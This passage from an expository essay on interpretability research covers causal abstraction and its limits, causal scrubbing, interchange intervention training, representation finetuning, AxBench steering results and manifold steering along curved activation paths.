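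I think the comparison with a larger swap is the best safeguard for someone who wants to know what the network does when left alone. Copying the first two neurons in full gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so that pair contributes nothing to the output in normal use. Copying the third neuron gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues' counterexample does not affect this comparison. The dispute has also cooled. Geiger co-authored the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper published in 2024.

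### A map that is too powerful

DAS may only rotate activation space. The definition of causal abstraction sets no such limit, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without one the definition excludes almost nothing. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
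- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and ordered in the right way, for the algorithm's steps to fit into it.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

Under these conditions, some alignment map gives a perfect IIA. Roughly, the activations still identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do and set the activations to produce that result. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

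The theorem only proves that such maps exist. To test whether training could find them, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the equality task from the original DAS paper, this map reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights. With rotations, the score had dropped in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables, but the drop disappeared when they used the more powerful map.

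They then turned to the name task and to Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Of the models they tested, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the maps reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most powerful map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, while the score for rotations rose roughly with the model's accuracy.

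The obvious remedy is to allow only rotations. This has worked well in practice, but Sutter and colleagues could find no principled reason for it, and networks may store some things in other ways. In 2024, Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger showed that small recurrent networks can store sequences in a form that no rotation separates. The same dilemma complicates the results of the 2025 competition built on *MIB*, in which maps that bend activation space beat rotations. Those maps may have scored better because they found variables that rotations miss, or because they did more of the computing themselves.

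Harder held-out tests help show whether a finding is real. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the test names had never appeared in training. An ordinary split between training and test data would not have revealed this failure. The Alpaca result looks stronger by the same standard, because its rotation worked on a price range it had not been trained on.

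Running the same search on an untrained network is an easy control that every such study should include. If the search scores as well there as on the trained network, the score is not evidence of what training produced. Researchers can also fix the map before looking at any results. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) does this by deleting some of a network's units and treating the smaller network as the explanation, so that each remaining unit corresponds to itself. That avoids the problem, but a pruned network may be no easier to understand.

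In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the theorem to an old philosophical argument, made by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, possibly after its variables are re-described. They use a small circuit for the equality task to show how much re-description can allow. One variable records whether the first pair matches, and another records the final answer directly. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but it matches exactly when the two stored values agree, so the circuit can be re-described as one that compares both pairs.

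They are inclined to accept even this as implementation. The re-description shows how to control the circuit in terms a person understands, and they think an explanation of a single fixed task needs to do little more. On that view the theorem is partly good news, since it guarantees that such controls exist. But the claim is trivial as an insight into one particular network, because every capable network would satisfy it.

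In their account, an explanation has to predict what happens on new inputs to be more informative. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by this algorithm should also be able to compare arrows, as long as the new symbols feed into the same internal variables. A map that follows how the network stores information might give reason to expect that, but a contrived map doesn't. This is their tentative case for rotations. In making it, they concede Sutter and colleagues' main point that causal abstraction needs an added assumption about how networks store information.

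### More than one explanation that passes

Even with a restricted map, several algorithms may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate. In one that computed XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), they found 85 different circuits, or parts of the network, that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways on average. When they started from algorithms instead, they found that more than one fitted the network perfectly, and that a single algorithm could fit it in several places.

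This refutes the claim that the method has found the one true algorithm. I don't think it refutes the method itself, which can still reject hypotheses, as it did for two of the four algorithms proposed for Alpaca. Some of the algorithms that pass are also compatible, as when one describes the same process in more detail than another. XOR is also an extreme case, because it has only four possible inputs and few swaps that could distinguish competing algorithms. A more complex task gives more chances to distinguish them, though nobody can list all the candidates for a large language model. A high IIA supports only the narrower conclusion that an algorithm did better than the named alternatives on the stated inputs.

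Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an explanation without having to choose one. Their method makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether each model's activations are as similar to those of the other model's variants as to those of its own. They tried it on 600 small transformers, each built to run one of six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different algorithms that both relied on sorting scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. If a small model and a large one scored high, researchers could study the small one instead, but they would still need to find an algorithm that explains it.

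### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, whose strictness Geiger had praised, developed its own test in *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022). An interchange intervention tests for a predicted change in the output, whereas causal scrubbing replaces as much of the network's activity as should be safe if the hypothesis is true, then checks that performance doesn't drop.

One hypothesis about the network that adds x, y and z is that a single location holds x + y. To test this on the base input 1, 2, 3, a scrub could replace that location's activations with those from the input 2, 1, 8, where x + y is also 3. It would replace the activations that hold z with those from another input where z is 3, and all activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with those from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the output should still be 6.

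| | Interchange intervention | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher swaps | The activations for one variable or a few, usually to a different value | Activations throughout the network, keeping the values that the hypothesis says matter |
| What the researcher measures | How often the output matches the algorithm's (IIA) | How much worse the model's average performance becomes |
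| What the test can miss | Parts of the computation outside the hypothesis, which keep their normal activations | Errors that cancel out in the average, and hypotheses so vague that they allow few replacements |

The 2025 *Causal Abstraction* paper by Geiger and colleagues treats scrubbing as one of the methods its theory covers, since scrubbing, like interchange interventions, copies activations from real inputs. Scrubbing is better at showing that an explanation has left something out, while interchange interventions are better at showing that a variable controls the output in the way claimed. A hypothesis that passes both tests is much safer to rely on than one that passes only one.

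### Explanations in words

The same standard applies to explanations in plain English. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of what each neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to, and scored each description by how well a model could predict the neuron's activity from the description alone. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests these descriptions in two ways.

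The observational test checks whether a neuron responds to everything its description covers and to nothing else. If the description is "days of the week", failing to respond to "Tuesday" is an error, and so is responding to "March". The intervention test treats the description as a causal claim. The researchers chose tasks in which the model has to use the concept, swapped the neuron's activation for its value on another input, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly.

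Even the descriptions that scored highest under OpenAI's method had high error rates in the observational test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect in the tasks. Wu and colleagues later cited this result as a warning against inferring causes from activation patterns alone. GPT-2 XL may still represent the concepts, because a model that spreads a concept over many neurons could lose any one of them without changing its answer. The problem may therefore be the practice of describing neurons one at a time as much as GPT-4's descriptions.

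## Training and steering models with interventions

Interchange interventions can also put a variable into a network. Whereas DAS learns where a variable is in a fixed network, interchange intervention training (IIT) trains the network until a chosen location holds the variable.

### Training a network to contain an algorithm

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, run the same swap on the algorithm and on the network, then penalise the network for any difference between the two outputs:

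$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{H},s,X)(b),\;\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{L}_\theta,s,\pi_X)(b)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $X$ is the variable, and $\pi_X$ is the part of the network chosen to hold it. The sum is over all pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. Gradient descent adjusts the weights used to process the source as well as those used to process the base. If the loss reaches zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

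A tiny network that computes "and" illustrates one training step. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons compute $h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. Without interventions, it answers correctly for all four possible inputs. The algorithm requires $h_1$ to hold the first input and $h_2$ the second.

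In one swap, the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and $h_1$ is copied from the source. The algorithm then computes "true and true" and outputs "true", but the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, which is below its threshold, so it outputs "false". One step of gradient descent on this pair raises the 0.45 to 0.501 and the 0.5 to 0.551, lowers the threshold to 0.949, and slightly increases the weights on both neurons. This raises the number of swaps that give the predicted output from 26 of the 32 possible to all 32, and the network's answers without swaps are still correct.

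Geiger and colleagues then tried IIT on a harder task. Each image contained four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. During training, certain digits never appeared in certain corners. For example, a 2 never appeared in the top right. The test used exactly these combinations.

| Training method | Correct answers on the test (%) | IIA on the test (%) |
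|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Also predicting each digit from its location in the network | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Extra images made by pasting digits into other corners | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| IIT | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| IIT, also predicting each digit | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| IIT without swaps between corners | 0.1 | 16.9 |

The last row explains much of the success. IIT worked only when the researchers also copied a digit's activations from the location for one corner to the location for another. This let the network train as if a 2 were in the top right without receiving such an image. Pasting the digits into new images provided similar training and worked almost as well.

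The two approaches differ more clearly on the sentence-comparison task from the group's earlier work with BERT. Extra training examples made BERT's answers perfect, but its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed very low. Interchange intervention training (IIT) brought both answer accuracy and IIA to nearly 100%, so it is the better choice when it matters which algorithm the model uses.

To use IIT, someone must supply an algorithm and a suitable place for it in the network. In the digit task, locations near the network's output did not work. In a third task, a network followed written commands to move around a grid. The best version of IIT raised accuracy from 56% to 80% on commands with new combinations of colour and shape. When the target lay in a direction missing from training, accuracy rose only from zero to 15%.

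### Copying a larger model, and explaining one

The algorithm in IIT can itself be a neural network. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by matching its outputs and some of its activations. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) also trained the student to match the teacher's output after the same swap in both models.

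The teacher was a 12-layer BERT, and the students had six or three layers. The best six-layer student had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 13.45, compared with 15.69 for standard distillation on the same data. Its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was 77.1, compared with 75.8. With three layers, perplexity was 24.9 instead of 29.5, and the GLUE score was 69.4 instead of 67.4. These gains are modest but fairly consistent across tests. The method doesn't make the student easier to understand, since the student learns to imitate another opaque network.

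Explaining a model's decisions requires knowing what it would have done if one thing had been different. For a restaurant review, that might require a second version in which the food is worse and everything else is the same, but people don't normally write such versions. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to write them for *CEBaB*. The writers started from 2,299 real reviews, changed the description of the food, service, ambiance or noise, and tried to leave everything else alone. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five other people then rated each text from one to five stars.

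With the edited reviews, researchers can measure the true effect of a change on any model that rates reviews by running the model on both versions and subtracting one output from the other. An explanation method has to predict that difference without access to the edited version. Changing the food from bad to good raised human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT model's ratings by 1.90. The same change in service raised human ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's by 1.42, so the model gave service too much weight.

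Abraham and colleagues compared six existing explanation methods with a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired combination of good and bad aspects and runs the model on it. Only two of the six matched the baseline on any measure, and none beat it overall. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the baseline used predicted labels for every aspect of the review and several of the methods did not.

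Four of the eight *CEBaB* authors, including Geiger, then worked with Amir Zur on a method that learns from such pairs. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) train a second model, the proxy, to give the same ratings as the original and to predict how the original's rating changes when one aspect changes. One version of the proxy receives the change as an extra token in its input. The other uses IIT to store each aspect in its own set of activations, so a researcher can change the food aspect to negative by copying its activations from a review with bad food.

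Both versions achieved the best results then reported on *CEBaB*. Training on its human edits gave them an advantage over the earlier methods, but they also did well when trained on pairs of real reviews matched by their labels, which are much easier to collect. A proxy can predict the original's ratings accurately and still compute them differently, so looking inside it may reveal little about the original. Wu and colleagues suggest using the proxy in place of the original, since it rated reviews about as well.

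### From swapping to finetuning

Representation finetuning (ReFT), which Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others introduced in 2024, turns the DAS swap into a way of teaching a model new behaviour. If $R$ now stands for just the rows of the rotation matrix that pick out the chosen subspace, the swap is

$$h_b + R^\top(Rh_s - Rh_b)$$

This subtracts the base's value in the subspace and adds the source's value. The main version of ReFT, called LoReFT, has no source input. It replaces the source's value with one computed from the current activations $h$:

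$$h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

- $Rh$ is the current value in the subspace.
- $Wh + b$ is the new value, where $W$ is a learned matrix and $b$ a learned list of constants.
- $R^\top$ converts the difference back into a change in the full list of activations.

In the two-neuron adding network, the input 1, 2, 3 produces the state (−0.6, 4.2), whose component along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is x + y = 3. Setting $W$ to zero and $b$ to 9 changes the state to (3, 9) and the output to 12, as the swap did. Setting $W$ to $2R$ and $b$ to zero doubles x + y on every input, which copying a single value could not do.

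Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ so that the model produces the desired text, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The usual low-parameter alternative is LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to a model's weight matrices. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, a LoReFT edit in a four-dimensional subspace has about 33,000 trainable numbers, the same as a comparable LoRA correction to one square weight matrix. LoReFT needs fewer parameters overall because it makes few edits, whereas LoRA usually corrects several matrices in every layer. In the 2024 paper, LoReFT used 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, and scored higher on commonsense reasoning but lower on arithmetic.

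DAS and ReFT share most of their mathematics but have different purposes. DAS searches for a value the network already computes. ReFT can insert any value that produces the desired text, so its success is weak evidence of how the model worked before the intervention.

### AxBench

By 2024, many researchers were controlling models by *steering*, which means editing activations while the model runs. In a talk, Geiger asked for comparisons of steering with prompting and finetuning. He suggested one setting where steering might be worth using, which is when a prompt contains so many instructions that moving some of them into activations would leave the model more room for reasoning.

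In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora, Geiger and colleagues ran the comparison Geiger had asked for. They used two layers in each of the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from published descriptions of SAE features. Each concept had 144 training texts. Another language model wrote the texts with the concept present, and the Gemma model's ordinary responses served as examples without it.

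The detection task was to tell whether a text contained the concept. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense, to identify methods that had only learned the word. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering task, the model had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any one gets 0 overall. For each concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to test it.

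| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

*Difference of means* takes the average activations of texts with the concept, subtracts the average activations of texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. *ReFT-r1*, introduced with the benchmark, reduces ReFT to a single direction. It learns to detect the concept along that direction and to produce the concept by adding the direction to the activations.

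The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. Using labels to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A direction that shows whether a concept is present may therefore have little effect on the model's output.

Prompting clearly scored highest, and its lead grew with model size. ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at the earlier layer of the 2B model, close to prompting's 0.70. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 and 0.40 at the two layers, while prompting scored about 1.07. With every steering method, increasing the strength made the models worse at following instructions.

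These results are mixed for the group. Among methods that edit activations, those derived from DAS performed best. LoReFT, which *AxBench* classes as finetuning although it also edits activations, beat both LoRA and full finetuning on average. But these results give users little reason to edit activations instead of writing a good prompt. *AxBench* tests only one concept at a time, so it does not cover the crowded prompts Geiger had in mind.

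In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend SAEs against part of this result. They blame the automatic descriptions of SAE features, and replace them with tags that users gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They match features to tags, keep the matches that look best for steering, and tune the steering strength for each. On several of the sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features did about as well as LoRA had done on *AxBench*.

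Prompting still ranked first. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their scores with LoRA results for different concepts. Their method selects concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, but someone who wants to control a model usually starts with the concept. This fits Geiger's 2024 objection to SAEs, that anyone who can say what a feature should do can use the same data to train a better one.

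### Steering along curves

Most steering methods push activations in a straight line. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 post with Geiger as first author, shows how that can fail. Its example is mountain car, a simulation in which a car in a valley has to build up speed to climb a hill. Researchers trained a network to predict the next image from the current one and a push to the left or right. When they plotted the network's activations for images with the car in different places, the points formed a curve ordered by the car's position.

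Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, give the details. To move the car from one place to another, linear steering takes evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two sets of activations:

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t) = (1-t)h_0 + t h_1$$

Manifold steering fits a smooth curve $s$ through the activations and moves along that instead. If $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two endpoints along the curve, the path is

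$$\pi_{\text{m}}(t) = s\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big)$$

In both formulas, $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The predicted images show the car moving smoothly up the hill along the curve, but along the straight line the car blurs and then jumps to its destination, because the line passes through activations that no real image produces. The string also bends back on itself, so a straight line can meet it again at a distant position, making the car appear there.

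Wurgaft and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along this curve and distances between the network's outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But for mountain car they calculated the "outputs" by comparing the same activations with the average activations for each position, so some agreement is inevitable and the images are better evidence.

The language-model experiments avoid this problem because they use the model's actual answers. Llama-3.1-8B represents the days of the week as a loop. Steering around the loop from Monday to Friday moves the model's answer through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Steering along a straight line makes the answer jump between days and sometimes produces words that aren't days. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve stayed on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal range of answers than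 outputs along a straight line.

The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would move the model's answers smoothly from one value to the next. The paths they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, though this was less clear for ages than for the other three. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's behaviour. It also suggests a way to limit the problem of overly powerful maps in causal abstraction, since a curve fitted to natural activations is less likely to introduce a computation the model doesn't perform.

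Two other 2026 papers help show when steering along curves is worthwhile. In tests on artificial data, *Curveball Steering* found that the advantage of non-linear steering grew with the curvature. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* tried to learn the geometry without labels. As the number of classes grew, the learned path departed from the model's own behaviour, even when it still ended in the right place.

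Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the days and the positions of the car before they fitted their curves. They name refusal and flattery as targets for future work, but nobody has such an ordering for either. Their experiments also changed only final answers, not the intermediate variables that causal abstraction was designed to find. They compared curved steering with straight-line steering but not with prompting, which had performed best on *AxBench*.
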